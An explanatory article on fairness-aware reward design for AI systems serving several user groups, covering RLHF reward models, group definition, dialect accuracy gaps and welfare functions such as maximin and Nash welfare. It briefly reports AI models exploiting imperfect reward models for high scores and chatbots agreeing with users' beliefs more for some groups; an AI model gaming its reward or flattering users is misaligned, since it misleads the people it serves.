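# Fairness-aware reward design for AI systems that serve several groups of users

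## What a fairness-aware reward is

A fairness-aware reward is a training signal for an AI system that depends on both the total benefit to users and how that benefit is distributed among groups of them. Many AI systems learn by acting, receiving a number that rates the result, and shifting towards actions that earned higher numbers. When one system serves many people, a single number has to combine the results for all of them, and the way the designer calculates it determines whose benefit counts and how much. Research on fairness-aware rewards combines reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from reward, with older work in economics and political philosophy on how to divide goods.

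### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a system observes its current situation, the *state*, and chooses an *action*. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and training changes the policy so that the system collects more *reward*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the simple example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random. Over many episodes, it learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm, because those choices bring more reward. The designer writes only the reward, and the thermostat learns the policy from it.

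Because an action can pay off late, training aims at the *expected return*, which is the sum of rewards over a whole episode, averaged over everything that chance might bring:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and T is the number of steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

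Recommender systems fit this description well. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) treats a music feed this way. The state is the user's history so far and the action is the next track. The reward is 1 for a like plus 0.1 times the fraction of the track the user heard, so a liked track heard to the end earns 1.1. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, a like ten tracks from now counts for about a third of a like now.

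Some very large platforms already run recommenders of this kind, though De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe them as largely experimental in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), YouTube uses a learned policy to pick from around a million videos, as one of several systems that supply candidates to a separate ranking model. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) states that a recommender trained partly by reinforcement learning handled about a quarter of all requests at the short-video company Kuaishou in 2025.

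### Learning the reward from people's preferences

Language model training uses a simplified version of the same scheme. The prompt is the state, the complete response is the action, and the episode usually ends there, so developers need no discounting. No instrument measures the quality of an answer directly, so developers estimate the reward from people's comparisons of responses.

The reward is built from *preference pairs*, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on the responses of many models. Asked who the South African president is, one model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a current source. The person preferred the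 second answer.

A *reward model* learns to predict such choices. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and a response. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for y₁ gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

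The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert points out. This matters for fairness because preference pairs show which response a person likes more, but not how well off that person is. To say that one group gets more from a system than another, a designer needs a common scale from another source.

With a reward model in hand, developers train the language model to produce responses that score well, while holding it near the model they started from:

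$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

The second term is the drift penalty. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the trained model and the *starting model* give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained model shifts towards responses that the starting model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how strongly drift is penalised. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the trained model can exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward model and get high scores for answers that are no better. The penalty also affects fairness, because if the starting model serves some group badly, a large β keeps the trained model close to that behaviour.

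### Fairness as a question of who gets how much

People who call an AI system unfair may mean different things. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) separates *distributive* fairness, which concerns how resources and opportunities are divided among people and groups, from *representational* fairness, which concerns how a system portrays them. For example, a lending model that turns down good borrowers from one district raises a distributive problem, while an image generator that draws every engineer as a man raises a representational one.

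Fairness-aware reward design concerns how benefits are distributed among groups of users. For a chatbot or a recommender, the benefit is mostly the service itself. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses the term "capability fairness" to mean that a language model performs equally well across groups, or differs only with good reason. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) notes that quality-of-service harms often occur as soon as the system produces its output, whereas a biased loan score causes harm only when someone acts on it.

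A system can pass a test of one kind and fail the other. Suppose a medical chatbot is polite about everyone but gives vague, outdated answers to questions in a minority language. A filter for offensive text would not flag it, though speakers of that language get much less from it than others do. The reverse happens when a chatbot helps all its users equally well but repeats a slur about some of them. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) concludes that representational problems may need their own methods, because comparing impacts on groups does not capture them. The two kinds of problem overlap, since a demeaning answer lowers the benefit to the person who reads it. A reward that measures benefit properly will reflect that loss, but it will not detect a demeaning answer about group B that only members of group A see.

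### An example with two groups

An example service has two groups of users, with 80% in group A and 20% in group B. The designer can choose among four policies. The *group utility* is the average benefit a policy gives to members of a group. The example uses invented figures and assumes that a unit of benefit means the same in both groups.

| Policy | Utility of group A (80%) | Utility of group B (20%) | Average over all users |
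|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3 | 7.8 |
| Q | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| R | 8 | 4 | 7.2 |
| L | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Ordinary training maximises expected reward. When the reward equals the benefit to whichever user arrives, the expected reward is the value in the last column of the table. Policy P has the highest of the four, 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8, so training selects it, even though P gives group B only 3 and no policy in the table gives that group less.

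The average counts every user once, which is the main argument for it, and no term in it singles out group B for worse treatment. But the larger group counts for four times as much, because a one-point gain for everyone in A raises the average by 0.8, compared with 0.2 for everyone in B. Moving from P to R lowers utility by one point for each member of A and raises it by one point for each member of B, so the average falls by 0.6. With A still at 8, R would have the highest average only if group B's utility were above 7. Other rules for weighing the groups select other policies from the same table.

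The 80% and 20% shares in the formula come from the training data rather than a decision by the designer, and the training data may not match the population the service is for. If members of B supplied only 5% of the data, P would score 8.7. The shares can also change in response to the policy. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a loop in which users who get poor recommendations engage less, which leaves the system with less data to improve their recommendations. In the example, if a quarter of group B stopped using the service under P, the average over the remaining users would rise from 7.8 to about 8.05, and a team that tracked only that average would see this as progress.

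How much the groups' interests conflict depends on whether the system can treat the groups differently. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of users belong to a majority and one third to a minority. In its smallest version, the recommender can show each user only one of two items, one valued only by the majority and the other only by the minority. If it ignores group membership, it does best on average by always showing the majority's item. The minority then gets nothing it values, and more data does not help. If the recommender can use group membership, it can show each user the item they value, and neither group loses anything. The table above describes the conflict that remains after such remedies. The designer can choose P, Q or R, but none of them is best for both groups.

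*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019) shows this kind of trade-off in a simulation of traffic lights at an intersection with eight lanes. The standard controller was trained to minimise the average wait over all lanes. It reached an average of 420.72 time steps but spread the waiting unevenly. A controller trained to give more weight to the lanes with the longest waits made the lanes far more equal and raised the average wait by 1.5%, to 427.05. The loss in average performance may be much larger in other cases, as in the example, where moving from P to Q lowers the average by a quarter.

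### Where fairness can enter

Designers can make a reward fairness-aware by changing the data or model it is learned from, changing the formula that combines the groups' rewards, or adding a penalty or constraint to the result.

The data and the reward model come first, so their errors affect every later stage. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* that demographic skews in preference data pass through the reward model into the finished language model. One can rebalance the data beforehand, but Choi and colleagues instead change the reward model's training to require that it predict preferences about equally well for each group. Accuracy alone is not enough, because groups may want different things. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) show in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* that fitting one reward model to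 everyone's pooled preferences lets the majority dominate. In the example, this stage produces the figures in the table. If the reward model puts group B's utility under Q at 2 when it is really 5, Q looks worse than P for both groups, and a later rule that rewards benefit gives no reason to choose it.

Once the designer has a trustworthy utility for each group, they can change the formula that combines these utilities. Weng proposes keeping each user's or group's utility separate during training and then applying a *welfare function*, a formula that turns all the utilities into one number to maximise. The average is one such function. *APPA* (2026), which trains one language model on feedback from several groups, compares three ways of combining their rewards: the plain average over groups, the reward of the worst-served group alone, and an adaptive formula that gives more weight to badly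 served groups while the disparity is large and returns to the average once it is small.

The remaining option keeps the average and adds a *fairness penalty*, a term that grows with the measured difference between groups. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024), a survey of the field, describes systems with several learning agents in which each agent loses reward for receiving much more or much less than the others. A constraint serves a similar purpose by setting a fixed limit on the gap between groups. If the limit is 4 points, P is excluded because its gap is 6, and R has the best average of the remaining policies.

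Changing the formula and adding a penalty can lead to different rankings of the same policies. Policy L gives both groups 3, so its gap is zero, but B gets the same as under P and A gets six points less. Any welfare function that rises whenever one group gains and none loses will rank P above L, while a heavy enough penalty on the gap will rank L above P.

Reuel and Ma found that definitions of fairness in this literature conflict, and that researchers often pick one without much justification. The choice is easier to defend if the designer takes the decisions in order, because each depends on those before it. The designer first has to settle which groups count and what benefit they are to share, since otherwise there is nothing to compare. The next decision is how to weigh one group against another, including the reference point for measuring gains and losses. The designer then chooses a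 measure of disparity to match, since a measure that suits one idea of fairness can mislead under another. Writing the result into training, as a corrected reward model, a welfare function or a penalty, makes sense only after these decisions.

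## Deciding which groups count and what they should share

In the example service, the two groups and a utility for each were given. Users of a real service differ in many ways, such as age, language, income and taste, and the designer has to decide which differences to track and which benefit to compare. If either choice is poor, disparities go unmeasured, and no later stage can adjust the reward to correct them.

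### Kinds of groups

Most work on fairness starts from demographic groups, often those listed in law. *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the UK Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination based on characteristics such as age, race and disability. Comparing these groups connects fairness measurements to known disadvantages and legal duties, but it misses needs that cut across the groups. If the fans of a minority music genre are half men and half women, a recommender can serve all of them badly and show no gap between the sexes.

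Grouping people by what they prefer suits the problem of majorities outvoting minorities. In Ling and Ziani's example, the minority is the users who value a different item. But this grouping doesn't identify people who want the same thing as everyone else and get less of it. Speakers of two dialects may both want correct answers, so their preferences don't distinguish them, even if one group gets correct answers less often.

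When nobody knows the preference groups in advance, an algorithm can cluster people whose recorded choices are similar, as the training method MaxMin-RLHF does. Clustering needs no sensitive personal data. However, the result can depend on how many clusters the designer chooses, and a large cluster may absorb a small group that supplied few comparisons. Clusters also have no names, which makes it hard for anyone outside the company to object that the wrong groups were used.

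Comparing users by one attribute at a time can miss disparities between combinations of attributes. Suppose there are four equally large groups. Men who write standard English and women who write in a dialect get a utility of 8, while women who write standard English and men who write in a dialect get 4. Men and women both average 6, and so do standard and dialect writers, yet half of all users get 4. The method of Choi and colleagues can treat a combination such as "married Asian woman" as its own group.

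Combining attributes to define groups leaves fewer users in each one. Two sexes, five ethnic categories and four marital statuses make 40 groups, so 10,000 users average 250 per group, and some groups will be much smaller. In Choi and colleagues' analysis, the sampling error in a fairness guarantee shrinks with the square root of the size of the smallest group. Halving that error therefore takes four times as many comparisons from the smallest group, whose members are the hardest to find.

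Groups can be divided until each contains only one person, and the fairness formulas do not specify where a designer should stop. Reuel and Ma note that in one formulation of fair reinforcement learning, a "user" can be an individual or a group. A designer who compares groups rather than individuals will miss some of the inequality within those groups.

### Users, raters and subjects

Papers often refer to "the group" without saying whether its members are users, raters or subjects. *Users* ask the system for something, *raters* supplied the preference data, and *subjects* are the people a text is about. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for a reference letter for an employee. The manager is the user, the employee is the subject, and the raters are the people whose preferences trained the chatbot to write letters. If the chatbot writes weaker letters for women, comparing results for male and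 female managers will not reveal it. Comparing how well the reward model predicts the choices of male and female raters may not reveal it either, because raters of both sexes may prefer the weaker letters.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) uses "first-person fairness" for effects on the user and "third-person fairness" for cases in which institutions use AI to make decisions about others. Choi and colleagues' formulas cover both, because their sensitive attribute can describe either the user or people named in the prompt, as in a question about whether Alice or Bob is better at maths. The same equation can therefore express two different requirements, and meeting one is not evidence of meeting the other.

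A reward that is supposed to share benefits among users has to put the users' groups before the raters' groups. Raters matter as evidence of what users want, and that evidence is skewed. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), preference data and other training data tend to over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. A designer with few raters from group B has to recruit more of them or assume that other people know what B wants.

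### How a designer learns who belongs to a group

The most direct method is to ask people which groups they belong to. This respects their own account of who they are, but many will decline to answer, and those who decline may differ from those who reply. The law also limits when people can be asked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, with limited exceptions, including explicit consent. In the US, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race or religion, with exceptions such as monitoring mortgage lending.

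A second method is to estimate users' groups statistically from data the company already holds. Meta, for example, uses surname and postcode to estimate race in its advertising system. First names can be used similarly. Participants in a survey of chatbot users in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) were told that someone might guess that "Jamal" is a Black person's name and "Zeyu" a Chinese person's. Such estimates can be useful for averages over many people and still be wrong about an individual. Privacy law also applies to them, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the restrictions on sensitive data cover data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly.

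The third method is to infer the attributes from the conversation, and Choi and colleagues suggest that a classifier or a language model could do this from the prompt. This creates a sensitive record that the user never chose to provide. The errors are also likely to be systematic. A classifier that recognises group B by its dialect will miss members of B who write standard English, and the chatbot may already serve those members best. The measured gap between the groups would then be too large.

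Random errors have the opposite effect, and the running example shows how strong it can be. Under policy P, group A gets 9 and group B gets 3, a gap of 6. Suppose that a classifier assigns 10% of each group to the other at random. The people it labels B are then 18% of all users who really belong to B and 8% who belong to A, and their average utility is

$$\frac{0.18 \times 3 + 0.08 \times 9}{0.26} \approx 4.85$$

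The people it labels A average 8.84, so the measured gap is 3.99. Although the classifier is right nine times out of ten, its errors shrink the measured gap by a third, and P now passes the 4-point limit that excluded it before. The errors distort the smaller group's average most, because a small fraction of the larger group, when mislabeled, makes up a large share of the people labeled as the smaller group.

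How much these problems matter depends on what the designer does with the labels. A few thousand volunteers who report their own group may be enough to measure a disparity or train a reward model, and the finished system does not need to know anyone's group. But Ling and Ziani's remedy shows each user the item that their group values, so it requires a label for every user at the moment of use. If the label is race or religion, treating people differently because of it may be unlawful discrimination.

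### Attributes that may affect treatment

Users want some differences in treatment. Choi and colleagues separate *sensitive* attributes, which should not influence the result, from *unrestricted* attributes, which may. In their example of an educational chatbot, age is unrestricted because the chatbot may explain fractions differently to an eight-year-old and an adult. Gender is sensitive because the chatbot's advice should not depend on whether the learner is a boy or a girl. The fairness test then compares boys with girls of the same age. La Malfa and colleagues similarly allow for a "legitimate factor". In their example of roads shared by human and AI drivers, the test compares the rewards of the two kinds of driver among cars with similar speed capacity.

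OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and romantic roleplay for users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18. The system is allowed to treat users differently by age but sometimes has to infer it, so an adult mistaken for a teenager gets a more restricted service.

Classifying an attribute as legitimate can also hide a disadvantage. If a tutor treats "prior attainment" as legitimate and girls in some region have had less schooling, comparing boys and girls of equal attainment will show no gap, even if the tutor gives every low-attaining pupil poor lessons. The law's list doesn't settle which attributes are sensitive either. Age is a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, but the Act allows different treatment by age when it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Classifying an attribute separately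 for each aspect of the service is more precise. For example, a tutor may adapt its vocabulary to a pupil's dialect, but the dialect doesn't justify more mistakes in arithmetic.

### The benefit to compare

In a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", the economist Amartya Sen asked what people who believe in equality should want everyone to have equally. Sen argued that people differ in what they need and in what they can do with the same resources. A person with a disability may need more income than others to move around freely, so equal incomes leave that person less able to do so. Equal satisfaction is also a poor guide, since a cheerful person may be content with very little. Sen proposed comparing basic capabilities instead, meaning what people are able to do. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen concluded that, because people differ, equality in one respect tends to bring inequality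 in another.

The same conflict arises when a tutor has 120 minutes to divide between two pupils, one who needs 10 minutes of help to master a problem and one who needs 30. If each gets 60 minutes, the first masters six problems and the second masters two. For each to master three, the first needs 30 minutes and the second needs 90. No split makes both time and results equal, so the designer has to choose whether to base the reward on time or results.

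*Satisfaction* is the easiest benefit to record, through likes and ratings. It has the weakness Sen identified, since people used to poor answers in their language may rate a mediocre one highly. Rewarding satisfaction also rewards agreement. In an exploratory analysis of small samples, *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reports that when users expressed beliefs, GPT-4.1 agreed with women more often than with men, by 19 percentage points. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) describes a related pattern in GLM 4.7 Flash, which moved towards a discussion partner's position more often when the partner was identified as Black rather than White. The group that gets more agreement is better off if the benefit is satisfaction, but worse off if the benefit is accurate information and some of those beliefs are false.

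*Task success*, such as passing a test or fixing a program, is closer to Sen's capabilities. But it depends partly on the user's skill and free time, so a gap in success is not always caused by the system, and many conversations have no clear task. Designers have more control over *answer quality*, and it is easier to grade, but a correct answer can still be useless to a reader who cannot follow it.

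Measuring benefits to users requires an accurate reward model, but *the accuracy of the reward model* is not itself a benefit, though it is sometimes presented as the thing to equalise. Even if a reward model estimated every utility in the running example perfectly for both groups, ordinary training would still choose P.

*Exposure* matters to people who depend on a system to be seen, such as musicians, sellers and job applicants. Reuel and Ma give the example of a video platform whose algorithm promotes white creators more than minority creators. The minority creators may then leave, making the content more uniform and viewers less satisfied too. A reward based only on viewers' immediate enjoyment would reflect the problem late, if at all.

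*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against prescribing any one fairness outcome for general-purpose systems, because their developers cannot foresee how they will be used. It recommends disclosing information and testing the system under different conditions. That is sensible advice for a regulator, but a designer who trains a system by reward cannot avoid choosing an outcome, because whatever the reward measures is treated as the benefit to users. *HALF* (2025) partly addresses this problem by weighting disparities by the seriousness of the harm, with a weight of 1 for general-purpose chatbots, 2 for education and 3 for the most severe uses. However, a pupil can use a general-purpose chatbot as a tutor, so weighting each conversation would fit better than weighting the product.

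### Whether chatbots serve some users worse

OpenAI's 2024 study of first-person fairness was an early large-scale test of whether a user's identity changes the responses they get. The researchers had ChatGPT models answer the same request for users with different names, such as John and Amanda, and compared the responses. The study drew on millions of real requests and covered two genders, four races and ethnicities, 66 tasks and six models. To protect privacy, the language model GPT-4o rated the responses to private chats.

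OpenAI found no difference in overall response quality between names, and accuracy was consistent across groups. GPT-4o rated differences between responses as reflecting a harmful stereotype in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to around 1% of cases in some domains with older models. Requests to write a story produced the most harmful stereotypes. GPT-4o's ratings matched human ratings more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the results on race are less certain.

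OpenAI now routinely evaluates its models with a harder version of the test. It uses more than 600 prompts chosen because an older model showed high rates of bias on them, and it compares only male and female names. The company divides the result by ten to estimate the difference in biased answers in ordinary use. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.00997 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5, where lower is better. These figures show no clear improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI was still using the test for GPT-5.6 in July 2026.

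Tests of this kind change the name and keep the wording of the request. Real users from different backgrounds also write differently, and studies that vary the wording find much larger gaps. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, took 279 factual questions in standard English and used a rule-based program to rewrite them in African American English and Indian English. Three models then answered every version, with these shares correct:

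| Model | Standard English | African American English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.7% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus | 60.2% | 52.3% | 48.4% |

The strongest model had the largest gaps, with 22 and 33 fewer correct answers out of 279. The smallest model's accuracy was too low for a gap to appear. The questions were short and a program rewrote them in dialect, so the exact figures may not hold for real users. Koul also used Claude Opus to discard questions whose meaning had changed in the rewriting. Opus may have discarded some because it misread the dialect, in which case the true gap is larger.

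*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) finds a similar pattern in other models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points in other dialects among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. The falls were steepest for Singaporean and African American English. Part of the fall is an artefact, because a model that sometimes guesses will get some of its lucky answers wrong on a second attempt in any dialect. But accuracy was also lower on average over the full set of questions, and lucky guesses do not explain that.

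One likely cause is a shortage of non-standard text in the training data. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) cites evidence that automatic quality filters disproportionately classify such text as low-quality and remove it. The way companies run their models can add to the risk. Many services save money by sending simple queries to weaker models, and some judge simplicity by length. Dialect speakers and second-language writers often omit small function words, so their queries are shorter. Koul compared 37,704 sentences by learners of English with their corrected versions and found that a length-based rule sent the original to a weaker model than the correction 1,272 times, and to a stronger one 474 times. In a test on 279 questions, Koul found no significant further loss of accuracy from this sorting.

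These results affect the utility a designer records for group B. If B consists of speakers of African American English, a test based on names may find that A and B get equally good answers even though B actually gets fewer correct ones. The designer would then record equal utilities for the two groups.

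## Choosing a rule for weighing one group against another

Once each group has a utility, the designer has to choose a welfare function, which determines how large a gain for group B would justify a given loss for group A. To compare welfare functions, we assume for now that the groups' utilities share a scale and a zero, so that a utility of 4 means the same benefit in either group.

### Properties of a fair rule

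Economists judge welfare functions by the general properties they satisfy. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, ask for three of these:

- *Pareto efficiency*: the rule prefers any policy that gives some group more and no group less. It must therefore rank policy P, which gives the two groups 9 and 3, above L, which gives both 3.
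- *Impartiality*: the rule ignores which group is which, so 9 for A and 3 for B is as good as 3 for A and 9 for B.
- The *Pigou–Dalton principle*: taking some benefit from a better-off group and giving the same amount to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

The move from P to R takes one point from A's utility and adds one to B's, so the Pigou–Dalton principle favours it. The exchange is even if each group counts once, but it is a large net loss if each user counts once, because A has four times as many members as B. The designer has to choose between these two ways of counting. The calculations below count each group once unless otherwise noted.

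### The average

The *utilitarian* rule maximises the average over all users:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i u_i$$

Here uᵢ is the utility of group i, pᵢ is its share of users and n is the number of groups. The moral case for the rule is that a unit of utility counts the same whoever receives it. The economist John Harsanyi also argued that people who did not know which position they would occupy would choose the rule with the highest average utility.

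The main objection is that the average does not depend on how benefit is distributed. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is higher when one user gets 10 and another gets 0 than when both get 4. The average is efficient and treats users impartially, but a transfer between two users leaves it unchanged, so it violates the Pigou–Dalton principle.

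Giving a neglected group a larger fixed weight may lead the system to neglect another group instead. Fan and colleagues imagine a delivery company whose system serves some locations badly. Its engineers raise the reward for deliveries there, and the system begins to neglect other places. The same can happen in the running example. Suppose a fifth policy, S, reversed the results of R, giving A 4 and B 8. With fixed weights of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, S scores 6.4 and R scores 5.6, although S leaves A as badly off as R leaves B.

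### The worst-off group first

*Maximin* looks only at the group with the lowest utility:

$$W = \min_i u_i$$

It gives 3 for P, 5 for Q, 4 for R and 3 for L, so it selects Q. The rule's best-known source is the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes them as not knowing their own social status, race, gender or abilities. Rawls argued that they would protect the worst position, since any of them might be in it.

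Maximin scores an outcome only by how well the worst-off group does. It gives P and L the same score, so it violates Pareto efficiency. With three or more groups, it can also violate the Pigou–Dalton principle. If three groups have 3, 5 and 9, moving a point from the third group to the second leaves the minimum at 3, so the maximin score does not improve.

*Leximin* fixes both faults by breaking ties. It compares the lowest utilities under two policies, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. P now ranks above L because, after the tie at 3, the next utility is 9 under P and 3 under L.

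The remaining objection to both rules is that a tiny gain for the worst-off group outweighs any loss to the others, as long as they stay above that group's original level. A policy that gave both groups 4.1 would rank above R, although A would lose 3.9 points for B to gain 0.1. In Weng's more extreme case, leximin ranks 1 for everyone above 0 for one person and 100 for each of the others.

### Priority with a limit

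On the *prioritarian* view in ethics, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to others can still outweigh it. *Generalised Gini welfare* is one way to write such a compromise. It sorts the groups from worst-off to best-off and gives the worst-off the largest weight:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, u_{(i)}, \qquad u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}, \qquad w_1 > \dots > w_n > 0$$

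The weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, P and Q both score 5.4 and R scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6, so the rule selects R. With 0.7 and 0.3, Q scores 5.3 and R 5.2, so it selects Q. The choice switches when the worse-off group's weight is two thirds, twice the other group's weight, because A loses two points for every point B gains in moving from R to Q.

Because the weights follow rank, policy S from the delivery problem scores 5.6, the same as R. The rule satisfies all three properties. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer note that suitable weights can bring it as close as one likes to the average over groups, to maximin or to leximin.

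Its weakness is that it weights groups only by rank. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a point for the worse-off group is worth 1.5 points for the other, whether the gap between them is a tenth of a point or a hundred points. The three properties also do not determine what the weights should be.

### Multiplying the utilities

*Nash welfare*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of the groups' utilities:

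$$W = \prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

Multiplying the groups' utilities gives 27 for P, 30 for Q and 32 for R, so this rule selects R. Any policy that leaves a group with nothing scores 0. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) explains that under this rule a transfer is justified if it raises the gainer's utility by a larger percentage than it lowers the loser's. Moving from P to R lowers A's utility by 11% and raises B's by 33%, so it is justified. Moving from R to Q lowers A's utility by 25% and raises B's by 25%, so it is not.

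Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more formal defence. They prove that, when every state has at least four actions, only Nash welfare and rules that rank policies identically satisfy four conditions. The first three are Pareto efficiency, impartiality and continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. The fourth is that the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of each group's utility under one policy to its utility under the other. Generalised Gini welfare fails the fourth condition, and maximin fails both the fourth condition and Pareto efficiency.

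Mandal and Gan also show that, if policies can be mixed at random, the Nash policy gives each of n groups at least 1/n of what it would get under maximin. With two groups, each gets at least half, and in the example B gets 4 of the 5 points that maximin would give it. With ten groups, the guarantee is a tenth, and in some problems a group gets barely more than that.

How convincing the proof is depends on the condition about ratios, which treats a fall from 10 to 5 as equally serious as a fall from 2 to 1. Someone who gives strong priority to the worse-off may reject that condition. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) raises the related objection that Nash's original derivation relies on a strong assumption that parties' utilities cannot be compared. That assumption suits strangers bargaining over a price, but a designer who has established a common scale has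 less reason to accept it, because it discards the comparison that the scale makes possible.

Nash welfare can also make a group worse off when a new option appears, a weakness noted in *Operational Research* (2023). A designer using Nash welfare to choose between only P and Q would pick Q, which gives group B 5. If R were also available, the designer would pick R, which gives B 4. Under maximin, a new option can never lower the utility of the worst-off group.

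### One formula for the whole range

*Alpha-fairness* connects the average, Nash welfare and maximin through one parameter, α. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) traces the formula to the economist Anthony Atkinson, who used it to rank income distributions. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) writes it as

$$W_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_\alpha(u_i), \qquad f_\alpha(u) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{u^{1-\alpha} - 1}{1-\alpha} & \alpha \ne 1 \\[2ex] \log u & \alpha = 1 \end{cases}$$

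At α = 0, the rule ranks policies by the sum of the utilities. At α = 1, it adds their logarithms, which gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin.

The parameter α sets how quickly extra benefit loses value as a group becomes better off. A small gain for a group with utility u is weighted by u to the power −α. If one group has utility 4 and another has 8, a small gain for the first counts the same as an equal gain for the second at α = 0, twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2. Each group's contribution depends only on its own utility, whereas in generalised Gini welfare it also depends on the group's rank. Alpha-fairness is therefore closer to the prioritarian view, in which priority depends on how badly off people are rather than on how they compare with others.

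The running example now looks like this:

| Rule | P | Q | R | L | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over users | 7.8 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 3.0 | P |
| Average over groups (same ranking as α = 0) | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | P or R |
| Generalised Gini, 0.6 and 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 3.0 | R |
| Nash welfare (same ranking as α = 1) | 27 | 30 | 32 | 9 | R |
| Generalised Gini, 0.7 and 0.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.0 | Q |
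| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | 1.556 | 1.633 | 1.625 | 1.333 | Q |
| Maximin | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Q |

For any α above 0 and below about 1.6, alpha-fairness selects R, and for larger values it selects Q. No rule selects L.

Counting users instead of groups changes these results. For Nash welfare, the designer does this by raising each group's utility to the power of its share of users. P then scores 9^0.8 × 3^0.2 ≈ 7.22, R scores 6.96 and Q scores 5.79, so Nash welfare selects P, as the average does. Alpha-fairness still selects R at α = 2, but it does not select Q until α is above 4. To tell how a company that uses Nash welfare treats a small group, readers therefore also need to know whether it counts users or groups.

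The parameter α is also hard to explain to the people it affects. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) suggests a threshold Δ, measured in the same units as utility, as an easier alternative. Groups within Δ of the lowest utility get special priority, and the rest count as they would in a plain sum:

$$W_\Delta = (n-1)\Delta + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{u_i - \Delta,\; u_{\min}\}$$

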